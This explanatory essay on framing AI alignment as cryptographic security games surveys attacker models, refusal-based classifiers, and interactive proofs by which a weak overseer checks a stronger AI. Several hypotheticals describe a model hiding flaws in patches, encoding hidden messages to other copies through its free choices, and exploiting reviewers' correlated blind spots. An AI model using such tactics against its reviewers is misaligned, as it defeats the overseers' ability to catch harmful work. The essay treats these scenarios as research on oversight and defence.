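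Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme can divide a secret among five people so that any three can reconstruct it and any two learn nothing about it. Its security doesn't depend on a problem being hard, though its users still have to trust that three of them won't conspire. Some proof systems also remain sound against provers with unlimited computation, and Guan and colleagues cite the claims of October 2026 as a reason to consider them for checking AI systems.

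## What would have to be defined before alignment could be stated as a security game?

Even a guarantee that needs no hardness assumption needs a definition of what counts as a break, and nobody has agreed on one for alignment. In the 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan described several ways to get harmful requests past the filters around AI models, then remarked, "These are all attacks, but we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!"

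Trying to write the definition for one job shows what is missing. A company uses an AI model to write patches, which are small changes to its software. A reviewer, either a person or another program, accepts or rejects each patch. The attacker wins if the reviewer accepts a harmful one.

The attacker could be an outsider, such as someone who files a bug report containing hidden instructions for the model. It could also be the model itself, if training has given it goals its developers didn't intend. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. The two attackers need different definitions, and the one for outsiders is much more developed.

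| | Public-key encryption | An outsider attacks the patch writer | The patch writer attacks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | any efficient algorithm | anyone who can influence what the model learns or reads | the model, using any strategy it can compute |
| Budget | PPT | PPT | the model's computation, perhaps including its training |
| Access | the public key and one ciphertext | some mix of the training data, the finished model and its inputs | the code, the reviewer's habits, and many attempts |
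| Winning rule | guess which message it was | the model produces a bad patch | the reviewer accepts a harmful patch, or a harmful series of them |
| Baseline | 1/2 | how often the model fails with no attacker | how often a well-meaning model of equal skill does harm |
| Parameter to raise | key length | none agreed | none agreed |

### A game for outsiders

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, wrote a security game for the outsider. They use the name AIOracle for any system that learns from data and then answers requests, including chatbots, classifiers and agents. It works in two phases, learning and inference:

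corpus ← GENERATE_DATA(source)
model ← LEARN(model, corpus)
result ← INFER(prompt, context, model)

The source represents all the information in the world, and GENERATE_DATA extracts training data from it. Learning can take several rounds, so an attacker may interfere with fine-tuning, for example, but not with the original training. For the patch writer, the prompt might be "fix this crash", the context would include the code and the bug reports, and the result would be a patch.

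The winning rule uses a predicate φ, which takes the prompt, context and result as input and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that φ cannot be implemented. For example, an assistant asked about your next meeting could reply that it is the one after your current meeting. The reply is correct but useless, and a user is needed to judge that.

An AIOracle is *p-complete* if φ returns 1 with probability at least p when nobody is attacking. (The requests may come from any PPT algorithm that hasn't seen the model.) The security game then adds an adversary, and a set of flags called ATK fixes its access:

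1. In each round of learning, the challenger draws a corpus. If the adversary has the flag inject_learn for that round, it may replace the corpus with its own.
2. LEARN updates the model. If the adversary has see_model for that round, it sees the result, including all the model's internal numbers.
3. After training, an adversary with black_box may query the model as often as its running time allows.
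4. The adversary chooses a prompt and a context. Without the flag inject_infer, the challenger replaces the context with an empty one.
5. The challenger runs INFER. The adversary wins if φ returns 0, unless the win was trivial.

An attacker who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly, then win the game by asking it whether they can. To exclude such wins, a second predicate, ψ, takes the record of the whole game as input. If the adversary can't touch the training data, ψ never applies. Otherwise ψ has to depend on how the adversary changed the data and what it asked afterwards. Villa and colleagues specify these inputs but not the rule itself, which would be difficult to write. An attacker who poisons the training data so that the patch writer leaves a back door has done much the same thing as the attacker in the elephant example, but a company would want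 its definition to cover the back door.

The adversary's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p),

since the model fails with probability up to 1 − p without any help. If the patch writer produces a bad patch 1% of the time on its own and 5% of the time under attack, the advantage is 0.04. Definition 3 of the paper calls an AIOracle ε-ATK-ψ-secure if every PPT adversary has an advantage of at most ε.

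This has the same form as the definitions for encryption and signatures, but it has no counterpart to the secret key. A program with one key written into it fails against nearly every other key, but a program with one manipulative prompt written into it may do much better because, as Villa and colleagues note, prompts that break one model can often work on others with a similar architecture. Any such program is a PPT adversary, so ε can't be smaller than its advantage. Retraining the model doesn't help much if the same prompt still works afterwards.

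### A writer and a filter

The main theorem in the paper lets designers analyse a system in parts. Suppose φ requires a patch to be both harmless (φ1) and useful (φ2). One AIOracle, which Villa and colleagues call "creative", proposes patches that satisfy φ2. A "boring" one reads each patch and accepts it only if it satisfies φ1. By Theorem 1, if both parts are complete and secure, so is the combination.

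The proof is a reduction. Given an attacker against the pair, we build an attacker against the writer by simulating the filter ourselves, and an attacker against the filter by simulating the writer. The pair fails only if one of its parts does, so the failure probabilities add:

1 − p ≤ (1 − p1) + (1 − p2).

If each of two parts works 99.9% of the time, both work at least 99.8% of the time, because the chance that either fails is at most the sum of their failure rates. Similarly, an attacker's chance of breaking the pair is at most the sum of its chances of breaking each part.

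The proof sketch seems to need one more condition. Suppose every patch the writer produces is both useful and harmful. The writer meets its requirement and a perfect filter rejects every patch, so the company gets none even though neither part has failed. The theorem therefore holds only if φ counts an empty result as acceptable whenever the filter was right to reject. That rule is sensible for safety, but it means that "complete" no longer guarantees that the system produces a patch.

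The proof doesn't require anyone to compute φ, so the theorem can hold for a predicate nobody can implement. But if nobody can implement φ, no challenger can run the game and determine who won, so a claim that some AIOracle is secure isn't falsifiable in the previous section's sense. Semantic security also allows functions that nobody can compute, but Goldwasser and Micali proved it equivalent to a game with two messages and a coin toss, where anyone can check who won. Nobody has found a similar substitute for φ.

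### Learning from data without revealing it

Villa and colleagues also proved that a common definition of privacy conflicts with completeness. In the privacy game, the adversary supplies n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. The challenger completes the training set with one of the candidates and trains a model on it. The adversary then inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used. If every adversary has an advantage of at most ε, the model reveals very little about any single example.

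Now train a classifier on n pictures of cats and dogs, and swap the labels one picture at a time until every cat is a "dog". By the privacy definition, each swap can change the probability that the classifier calls a new cat "cat" by at most 2ε. All n swaps together can change it by at most 2nε. But a classifier that is right with probability p has to go from saying "cat" with probability p to saying it with probability 1 − p. So 2p − 1 ≤ 2nε, or

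p ≤ 1/2 + nε.

This is a hybrid argument, used here to prove an impossibility result. If ε is negligible and n is polynomial, the classifier does barely better than random guessing.

The conflict is only with cryptography's requirement that the leak be *negligible*, which no useful learner can meet. The bound still allows an accurate classifier that leaks only a tiny amount about each picture, since 99% accuracy on a million pictures requires ε to be at least 0.49 in a million. The proof also assumes that category names don't matter, but a model that already knew what a cat looks like could ignore the swapped labels.

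Villa and colleagues suggest removing confidential data before training, treating it differently during training, or adding a clause to φ that forbids results that reveal it. Each option requires someone to decide which data is confidential, and this is another judgment of the kind φ was supposed to supply.

### The model as the attacker

The AIOracle framework treats the model as something to defend. Villa and colleagues define security as stopping malicious actors "other than the model itself", and treat harm from the model's own shortcomings as a separate problem, which they call safety.

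Part of the framework still carries over. The filter is secure only if no efficient algorithm can find a harmful patch that it accepts. A malicious patch writer is an efficient algorithm, so we can stop assuming that the writer is trustworthy and treat it as the adversary in the filter's game. But somebody has to build the filter, which Villa and colleagues expect to be about as complex as the writer. They suspect that this is unavoidable.

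In encryption, the honest users have far less work to do than the attacker, so even a cheap phone can protect a message from a government. With an AI system, the attacker is the most capable party. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many proposals for training safe AI have humans or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute runs, describes this as a trusted verifier with limited computation dealing with a more powerful prover it can't trust. Complexity theorists have protocols for some versions of this situation.

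The limit on the model's computation is also hard to define. A trained network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, but counting only those steps would leave out the far longer training computation that set its weights. The weights may contain the results of work the model could never do while writing one patch, so a cautious definition would count the training too. Bernstein and Lange's precomputed table for elliptic curves raised the same difficulty. Much alignment work treats a system's limits as limits on computation, and UK AISI has asked whether other models of limited rationality would predict different behaviour.

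As for access, cryptographers would assume that the model knows exactly how the reviewer works. Guarantees in machine learning often assume an adversary who knows much less. Vaikuntanathan's example is a standard method of compressing data, which multiplies each point by a random matrix and nearly preserves the distance between any two points chosen before the matrix. Someone who knows the matrix can choose points that are far apart but become almost identical when compressed. If the method compresses (x, y) to 3x − 4y, for example, then (0, 0) and (400, 300) both become 0, although they are 500 apart. Even an attacker who can only submit points and see the outputs can learn enough to find such pairs. Similarly, a reviewer that does well on last year's patches may do badly on patches from a model that has studied the reviewer.

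The overseer also has unusual access. Unlike a verifier in a real cryptographic protocol, a company can restart the party it is checking. It can copy the patch writer, give a thousand copies the same task, change one line of the bug report, and examine the network's internal state each time. This helps only if the copies behave as the original would in real use. A cryptographic reduction comes with a proof that the adversary behaves in the reduction as it would in a real attack, but a test environment for an AI system may differ from the real one in ways the model can detect.

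The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and continue training until the estimate is low enough. This would replace a search through possible attacks with a calculation. But the plan also requires a mathematically well-defined function, "even a slow and impractical one", to score the model's outputs, so somebody must still define a bad outcome.

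### Honesty as a substitute for harmlessness

Defining a harmful patch is difficult even for a single company. A patch that turns off a security log might be sabotage or a reasonable way to save disk space. Users, developers and regulators may also disagree, and Villa and colleagues expect those disagreements to appear in φ. Something narrower than harm may be easier to define, and UK AISI's alignment team chose honesty as an initial focus.

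The Alignment Project offers a draft definition of honesty, which it calls an initial guess. Under this definition, a model is honest on a certain kind of question if no small circuit (of a class borrowed from a paper on debate) is more than about ε better than chance at telling the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. A *circuit* is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and a small circuit represents a test that needs little computation.

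Suppose the patch-writing model tells the reviewer that each patch is safe, and is wrong 5% of the time. Under this definition, the model is dishonest if a small circuit could pick out the wrong claims, presumably because the model could have applied that test itself. If the mistakes all involve bugs that no such test could detect, the model is honest even though it is sometimes wrong. The Alignment Project wants honesty, a weaker property than correctness, for questions that nobody can answer with certainty, where an overseer can hope for no more than the model's best guess.

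The definition resembles indistinguishability, with the circuits as the adversary, and it also has to specify what the adversary can access. If the circuits saw only the model's statements, a model could pass by disguising its lies well. If they can also use the model's computation, a deliberate lie should be harder to hide, because somewhere in that computation the model treats the false claim differently from a true one. "Better than chance" also has to be defined carefully, because here a circuit that always answers "correct" is right 95% of the time without detecting anything.

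### Harm spread over many patches

A winning rule applied to one patch at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. There are usually many good ways to fix a bug, and the reviewer has no reason to prefer one. A model with its own goals could choose the fix that best serves them each time. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the *exploitable search problem*. In its example, a model gives sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. *How to safely use an optimizer* raises a similar worry about a powerful program that finds good solutions but may have picked them for another purpose.

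The model can also use its free choices to send messages. If there are 1,024 equally good ways to write each patch, choosing one of them encodes 10 bits. A hundred patches could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of instructions to another copy of the model, and every patch would still pass review.

Pfau and Irving want the model to choose at random among equally good solutions. Rewarding randomness directly doesn't work well, because the model can satisfy the requirement by varying the names of its variables while leaving the dangerous choices alone. Their alternative is a game between two AI players, Alice and Bob:

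1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some solutions "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the test, proposes a solution.
3. If the test doesn't label her solution evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a solution that scores about as well and isn't evil by the same test.

Alice doesn't know which features Bob will object to, so she has to spread her choices. With unlimited computation, the only equilibrium has Bob pick one solution at random to forbid, while Alice picks uniformly among the high-scoring ones. Pfau and Irving also assume that every bad solution has a good one nearby with a similar score, which would be true if the bad patches were good patches with a removable flaw. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's solutions are good.

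A probability of one half is a modest guarantee. If the choices are independent, a plan that needs 20 particular patches to be flawed succeeds about once in a million attempts. But a plan that can use any 20 flaws will have them after about 40 patches. A commenter on the proposal objected that the game might make a well-behaved model worse, since Bob could choose tests that label harmless solutions evil and so push Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that harmful solutions are rare among high-scoring ones, so a player who samples widely would seldom choose them. A later reply conceded that the game probably can't keep the total probability of harm low when a single flaw would be catastrophic. The game may do better at stopping a model from coordinating many small flaws.

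It is also unclear whether the guarantee still holds when Alice and Bob have limited computation. The proposed experiment is to train a model on code with vulnerabilities, then have it play the game and check whether the vulnerability rate returns to normal. The critic in the comments preferred penalising the model for deviating from what a careful human would have written, which might work better but requires capable humans to write the examples for comparison.

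### A thousand failures a day

Even with a perfect test for harm, the definition would need a baseline. Villa and colleagues use the failure rate without an attacker, but subtracting it can hide an attack by the model itself. Suppose a well-meaning patch writer accidentally introduces a serious flaw in 1% of its patches. A malicious one could also put serious flaws in 1% of its patches but choose the ones that protect passwords or payments, and its advantage would still be zero. The Alignment Project expects more strategic mistakes to do more harm, and is looking for a way to formalise this.

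The failure rate also has to be far lower than one might expect. An AI system that takes a billion actions a day and fails with probability 10^−6 on each will fail about 1,000 times a day. To expect only one failure in about three years, the rate would have to be 10^−12. Encryption can reach such rates with little extra computation, because each extra bit of key halves the chance of guessing it. Definition 3 has no comparable parameter, and it isn't obvious what one would be for an AI system.

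The number of reviewers is a natural candidate for the security parameter. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of harmful patches, twelve reviewers all miss the same harmful patch with probability 10^−12. That figure depends on the errors being independent, and the Alignment Project warns that human judges share systematic biases that make their errors highly correlated. If all the reviewers miss the same 1% of harmful patches, adding more of them never gets the failure rate below 1%, and a model that can find this blind spot and write patches to fit it will get a harmful patch accepted every time.

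### Letting the reviewer refuse

Some security definitions that look impossible to meet can be met if the defender may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves this for classifiers. A classifier learns from examples drawn from a distribution P, and then an attacker chooses what it has to classify. If the classifier must always answer, no useful guarantee is possible, because some of the new examples may be unlike anything in training. Even if the classifier is wrong about only one example in a million, an attacker who finds that example can submit it repeatedly.

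A classifier that always refuses never makes an error, so the definition needs a completeness condition as well. Writing Q for the attacker's distribution, it requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(refusal rate on P) + (error rate on Q) ≤ ε.

The definition limits refusals only on ordinary examples. On the attacker's examples, refusing nearly everything may be the right response.

As a simple case, suppose each patch has a numerical score, and patches are harmful when the score falls in some unknown interval. All the patches in the training set were harmless, so the interval must lie entirely in one gap between their scores. In each new batch, the reviewer rejects all the patches in any gap that contains more than k of them and accepts the rest. At most k harmful patches can get through, wherever the interval is. The reviewer has to see the whole batch before deciding, because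 a cluster of new patches is suspicious even if each one looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that learning even such simple rules is impossible without unlabelled examples from the attacker.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, first learns a rule h from the labelled examples. The attacker sees h, the training data, the true rule and the algorithm's code, and may use unlimited computation to build a batch of examples. Rejectron then searches the same class for another rule that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch. It refuses every example on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining examples until no such rule exists. The true rule also agrees with h on the training data, so if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted examples, the search would not have ended. Rejectron never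 refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses others from the same source.

This guarantee holds against every strategy and needs no hardness assumption. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes it as the first of its kind for arbitrary classes of bounded *VC dimension*. VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is by the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. In experiments on handwritten letters, a simple version trained on lower-case letters stayed accurate when the test included capitals or many copies of a misclassified letter. Most of the letters it refused to classify were capitals or the attacker's copies.

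The error falls slowly with more data, though. It is roughly √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d, with n training examples and n test examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. For intervals, n = 1 million gives an error bound of about 0.9%, and reaching 10^−6 by the same bound would take n of about 2 × 10^14. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, whereas adding one bit to a key halves the chance of guessing it.

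The theorem also assumes the rule for what is harmful stays the same between training and use and belongs to a class the designer knows. A patch reviewer could plausibly work in daily batches, as the algorithm requires. But it would also need a large collection of correctly labelled patches, and if the model can write flaws too subtle for people to notice, some of the patches labelled harmless will contain them.

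## How can a weak overseer check a stronger AI that may use any strategy?

A reviewer who can't spot subtle flaws could instead ask the AI system to prove that its patch passes some test. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, and a good check works no matter how the AI came up with the proof. Computer scientists have studied such checks since 1985, when László Babai and, separately, Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*.

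In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted *prover* makes a claim and answers questions from a weaker *verifier*, which can make random choices and then accepts or rejects the claim. The proof must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be *sound*, meaning that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim, except with small probability. Like the security definitions for encryption and signatures, soundness doesn't restrict the cheater's strategy. In alignment, the AI system is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

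### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an AI system outputs C as the product of two 1000 × 1000 matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product by the school method takes 1000^3, or 10^9, multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check. The verifier picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 3 × 10^6 multiplications.

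Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI claims 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error, because the zero in r cancels the second column of C, which contains the wrong entry.

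Any wrong answer fails the check at least half the time. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr equals that entry times r_j, plus terms that don't involve r_j. Once the coins for all the other positions have been tossed, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes this total zero, so the verifier rejects C with probability at least 1/2. The argument is the same whether C has one wrong entry or a million, and whether the errors are accidents or a very intelligent system's best attempt to deceive.

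Forty trials leave a chance of error of at most 2^−40, a little under the failure rate of 10^−12 that a system taking a billion actions a day would need. They take about 1.2 × 10^8 multiplications, roughly an eighth as many as redoing the work. For matrices 100 times as wide, the check takes less than 1/800 as many multiplications as the school method. The number of trials works like a key length, since each extra trial halves the chance of error.

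The AI has to hand over C before the verifier draws r. If the AI knew that r would be (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column of C.

### Proof by conversation

Freivalds' test relies on the structure of matrix multiplication. For other computations, the prover and verifier may need to talk for several rounds. Take the earlier three-switch puzzle, in which five of the eight settings obey both "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". To prove that the count is five, we write the rules as arithmetic:

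g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz).

If x, y and z are all 0 or 1, g is 1 when the setting obeys both rules and 0 when it doesn't. The count is therefore the sum of g over all eight settings. g also has values at points such as x = 10, which don't correspond to any switch setting but are useful for catching lies.

1. The prover adds up g over the settings of y and z only, and sends the result as a formula in x. An honest prover sends x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to the claimed 5.
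2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10, from the numbers below a large prime p. The formula now commits the prover to a new claim, that the remaining sum is 12 when x = 10.
3. They do the same for y and then z. At the end there is nothing left to add up, and the verifier computes g at the random point itself.

A prover who claims that the count is 6 can't send x + 2, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, but it could send 2x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x they almost certainly differ. At x = 10, the prover has to defend a sum of 22 when the true sum is 12. Each round replaces a false claim with another false claim about a smaller sum, until the verifier can check the last one alone. The chance that a false claim becomes true along the way is at most 4/p. With n switches, this takes n rounds, while counting directly takes 2^n steps.

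Soon after other researchers devised this *sum-check protocol*, Adi Shamir used its idea to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems whose answers an efficient verifier can check through an interactive proof. An efficient verifier can therefore check answers that might take it longer than the age of the universe to find.

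The honest prover may need that long too, which makes the theorem useless for real AI systems. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this with *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover is efficient and the verifier does much less work than the prover. In their protocol, known as GKR, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the size of the computation, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). The verifier's time grows roughly with the length of the input plus the *depth* of the computation, which is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. Khovratovich and colleagues' attack doesn't work against GKR when a live verifier tosses its own coins.

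### Proofs and arguments

All these guarantees hold against provers with unlimited computing power, a property cryptographers call *statistical soundness*. Because the theorem sets no compute budget, we don't have to decide whether a model's budget should include its training.

*Computational soundness* covers only efficient cheating provers, and a protocol with only this kind of soundness is called an *argument*. Arguments can be shorter and faster. In a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian, the prover writes out a long proof and uses a hash function to compress it into a short fingerprint. The verifier then asks for a few randomly chosen parts of the proof, and the prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint. But a prover who can find collisions in the hash function could match one fingerprint to two different proofs and choose between them after learning which parts the verifier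 wants. An overseer who relies on an argument is therefore assuming that the AI hasn't found an attack on the hash function.

### When the computation has to ask a person

The sum-check protocol needs a formula for everything the computation does, and nobody has a formula for human judgment. Chen and colleagues use the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. The contract's quality depends on what a lawyer would think of each passage, but having a lawyer read every passage to produce one training label would cost too much.

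The lawyer is modeled as an oracle. In the patch-writer example, suppose the company's review procedure breaks a large patch into 20,000 yes-or-no questions for an experienced engineer, then combines the answers into a decision. The AI claims that this procedure would approve its patch, and the company wants to check the claim without asking all 20,000 questions.

The proof system therefore has to relativize, meaning that its guarantee holds whatever the oracle computes. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of UK AISI have argued that an interactive proof result is irrelevant to AI safety unless it relativizes. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativize, because its sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating the formula at a point such as x = 10, where the variable is neither true nor false. An engineer acting as the oracle can say whether line 1 or line 2 of some code looks safe, but can't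 answer the same question about line 10/7, which doesn't exist.

No protocol can solve this for every procedure. Suppose the company approves a patch only if the engineer would answer yes to all 20,000 questions, and a protocol lets the verifier ask just 500 of them. When all the answers are yes, at least one question is asked in at most 2.5% of runs. Suppose the engineer would answer no to only that question. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program but tell it that the answer was yes. Unless the verifier asks that question, the conversation is identical to one about a good patch, so the verifier accepts the bad patch at least 97.5% of the time.

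*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves an impossibility result of this kind for an oracle whose answers are random, even for interactive protocols that only have to stop efficient cheaters. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the computation behind this result as an enormous table of random bits in which the prover claims that some row is all zeros. It compares the rows to molecules and the columns to laboratory tests. One failed test rules a molecule out, and the molecule's other results don't reveal which test it failed.

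### Spot checks on a robust computation

The impossibility proof depends on a single answer deciding the outcome. Chen and colleagues instead consider *ε-robust* computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the procedure approves a patch when at least 70% of the answers are yes, but the engineer would answer yes to only 60% of the questions about a particular patch. A cheating AI would have to misreport at least 2,000 of the 20,000 answers to get that patch approved.

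If every false result needs more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, an overseer can find a wrong answer by checking a random sample. The probability that 541 random checks miss every wrong answer is below 0.95^541, which is just under 2^−40. At five minutes a question, checking all 20,000 questions takes about 1,700 hours, while checking 541 takes about 45. A procedure with 20 million questions would need no larger a sample.

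Spot checks alone aren't enough, though. The AI has to settle on its answers before it knows which ones the verifier will check, or it could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. The verifier also needs to know that the AI asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

Chen and colleagues' protocols handle this with an *interactive proof of proximity*. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a long string is close to one for which the procedure approves, while the verifier reads only a few of its entries. Here the string is the list of questions and answers. The verifier gets those few entries from the AI, checks the answers with the engineer, and uses the GKR protocol to check that the questions are right.

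Procedures in which later questions depend on earlier answers are harder to check, because there may be several lists close to the true one, and a cheating prover could switch between them as the conversation goes on. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions. The checksums come from error-correcting codes, and two different lists that are both close to the true one can't have the same checksum. This guarantee doesn't depend on any hardness assumption.

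The table gives the resources their four protocols use, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle questions, D the depth, d the number of levels of questions, and 2^−σ the chance of error.

| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle questions asked | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | every prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
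| Robust, with later questions depending on earlier answers | every prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, using a hash function | efficient provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | efficient provers | n | 1 | logarithmic |

The protocols that are sound against every prover save the engineer's time but not necessarily the computer's. With ε at 5% and 20,000 questions, εℓD is 1,000 times the depth, so the verifier's computer does more than 20,000 steps when the depth exceeds 20. This is usually worthwhile because computer time costs far less than an engineer's. The protocol that uses hashing is much faster, but a cheating prover may succeed up to half the time in a single run, so the verifier has to repeat it.

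The last protocol needs only one question because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. If the AI lies about even one answer, its polynomial differs from the true one, and checking a single random point will probably expose the lie. Human judgment is unlikely to have this structure. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts then has to compute the polynomial's value at a point outside the database, and that value generally depends on all the entries.

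### Which procedures are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that a procedure based on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave making this precise as an open problem.

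Redundancy of that kind doesn't help much when the overseer is looking for one hidden flaw. Suppose the procedure rejects a patch if any of the 20,000 questions reveals a problem, and the company asks k people each question. To hide one problem, the AI has to misreport about half of the k answers to one question, which is about 1 in 40,000 of all the answers, whatever k is. Random checks would need to cover most of the answers to find such a small fraction reliably, so they save almost no work.

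Robustness requires every serious flaw to affect many answers. The company could achieve this by asking about large, overlapping pieces of the patch, so that each flaw appears in many questions. But each question would take longer to answer, and a person reading a large piece is more likely to miss the flaw. Quality judgments that average over many parts, like the score for a long report, seem to suit this requirement much better than the search for a single back door.

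The theorem also makes the honest prover's task easier than an AI system's would be in practice. The prover can consult the oracle as often as it likes, whereas a real system would presumably have to predict what the engineer would say. If an honest AI predicts correctly 99% of the time, a verifier that makes 541 checks and allows no mismatches will reject it in more than 99% of runs. The verifier could instead accept up to 2.5% mismatches. Suppose the honest AI is wrong on 1% of questions and any false result requires wrong answers on at least 5%. By a standard bound on random samples, about 3,500 questions are then enough to keep the chance of rejecting the honest AI and the chance of accepting a false result each below 2^−40. The theorems also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, while real engineers get tired and change their minds.

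### Answers with a signature

Chiesa and colleagues get around the impossibility result in a different way, without requiring robustness. The oracle digitally signs each answer, so the prover can show the verifier that an answer is genuine without the verifier asking the oracle again. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, their protocol covers every computation with a signed oracle, including the one that needs 20,000 yeses.

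It can also keep the underlying data private. For example, an employer could check that a doctor would find an employee fit to work without seeing the medical records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures, no protocol can provide this sort of privacy for every oracle-aided computation, even if the verifier has plenty of time.

The signer must keep the signing key secret and sign only genuine answers. Signing suits a database or a laboratory, whose answers are easy to sign. It is less useful when the oracle is a person, because the engineer still has to answer all 20,000 questions.

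### Rewinding the AI

The robust protocols assume that the verifier can only exchange messages with the prover, but an AI system usually runs on its overseer's computers. Guan and colleagues use this in what they call *rewindable interactive proofs*, where the verifier can restart the prover from an earlier point. Reductions have long done the same to a hypothetical adversary in security proofs.

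The AI first computes and stores a long proof string containing its claimed oracle answers and all the intermediate steps of the computation. The string is in an error-correcting code, so any two valid strings differ in many places and the verifier needs to read only a few symbols. The verifier then saves a snapshot of the AI and asks for one symbol at a time, restoring the snapshot before each new request.

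Restoring the AI to the same snapshot before each question stops it from adjusting each answer to fit its earlier answers, as it could in a single conversation. Its reply can depend only on the snapshot and the current question, so it has exactly one reply for each position. Those replies form a fixed string, even if the AI never wrote it down, so a cheating AI can do no better than one that published its whole string in advance.

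Earlier methods of making a prover answer from a fixed string had drawbacks. Using a hash function adds a hardness assumption. Asking a second, isolated prover one of the same questions can expose inconsistent answers, but it divides the chance of catching a lie by the number of questions. Rewinding needs no hardness assumption and does not reduce soundness.

The main theorem covers any robust computation whose oracle questions are short. After the verifier has processed a description of the computation once, each check takes time roughly proportional to n + m + 1/ε, where m is the length of the output, and uses about 1/ε oracle questions. The size of the computation affects this time only through logarithmic factors. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation, plus a term of about 1/ε. A single run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, even if the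 prover has unlimited computing power. This bound is the sum of three others: 1/12 for a string that isn't close to any valid one, 1/12 for a wrong symbol that gets past the decoder, and 1/6 for a sample that misses all the false oracle answers.

With ε at 5%, each run uses 36 oracle questions, and 26 runs, or 936 questions, bring the error below 2^−40. One longer run can reach the same error bound with fewer questions, as Guan and colleagues' software does.

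Rewinding also reduces the prover's work. Deployed proof systems that use hash functions usually aim for 128-bit security, because a cheater can keep trying in private until it finds a proof that works. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, so an error of 2^−40 is acceptable. On a benchmark of proving hash computations, with no oracle, the rewindable prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover in a leading conventional system.

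### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels, and it was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation ran the classifier on many such views of the same image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the predictions matched it.

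The number of views ranged from 2^8 to 2^26, or about 67 million. The median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, so the verifier needed about the same number of oracle queries throughout, with a median of about 76 for an error of 2^−40. For the largest computations, this was 840,000 times fewer queries than direct evaluation. The verifier was slower than direct evaluation below about seven million views, but took about an eighth of the time at 67 million.

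The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the largest computations. The slowdown would likely be smaller in real use, because the experiment looked up the classifier's guesses in a precomputed table. If each oracle answer required running a large model or asking a person, the prover's extra arithmetic would add proportionally much less time.

The task didn't need the protocol, because a verifier can estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about 76 views and counting the votes. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated than counting the answers, or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither. Guan and colleagues also chose the 50 images for their robustness, so the results don't show how often realistic tasks are robust. And they ignored the work of saving and restoring the prover, although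 restoring a large model means copying its state before every query.

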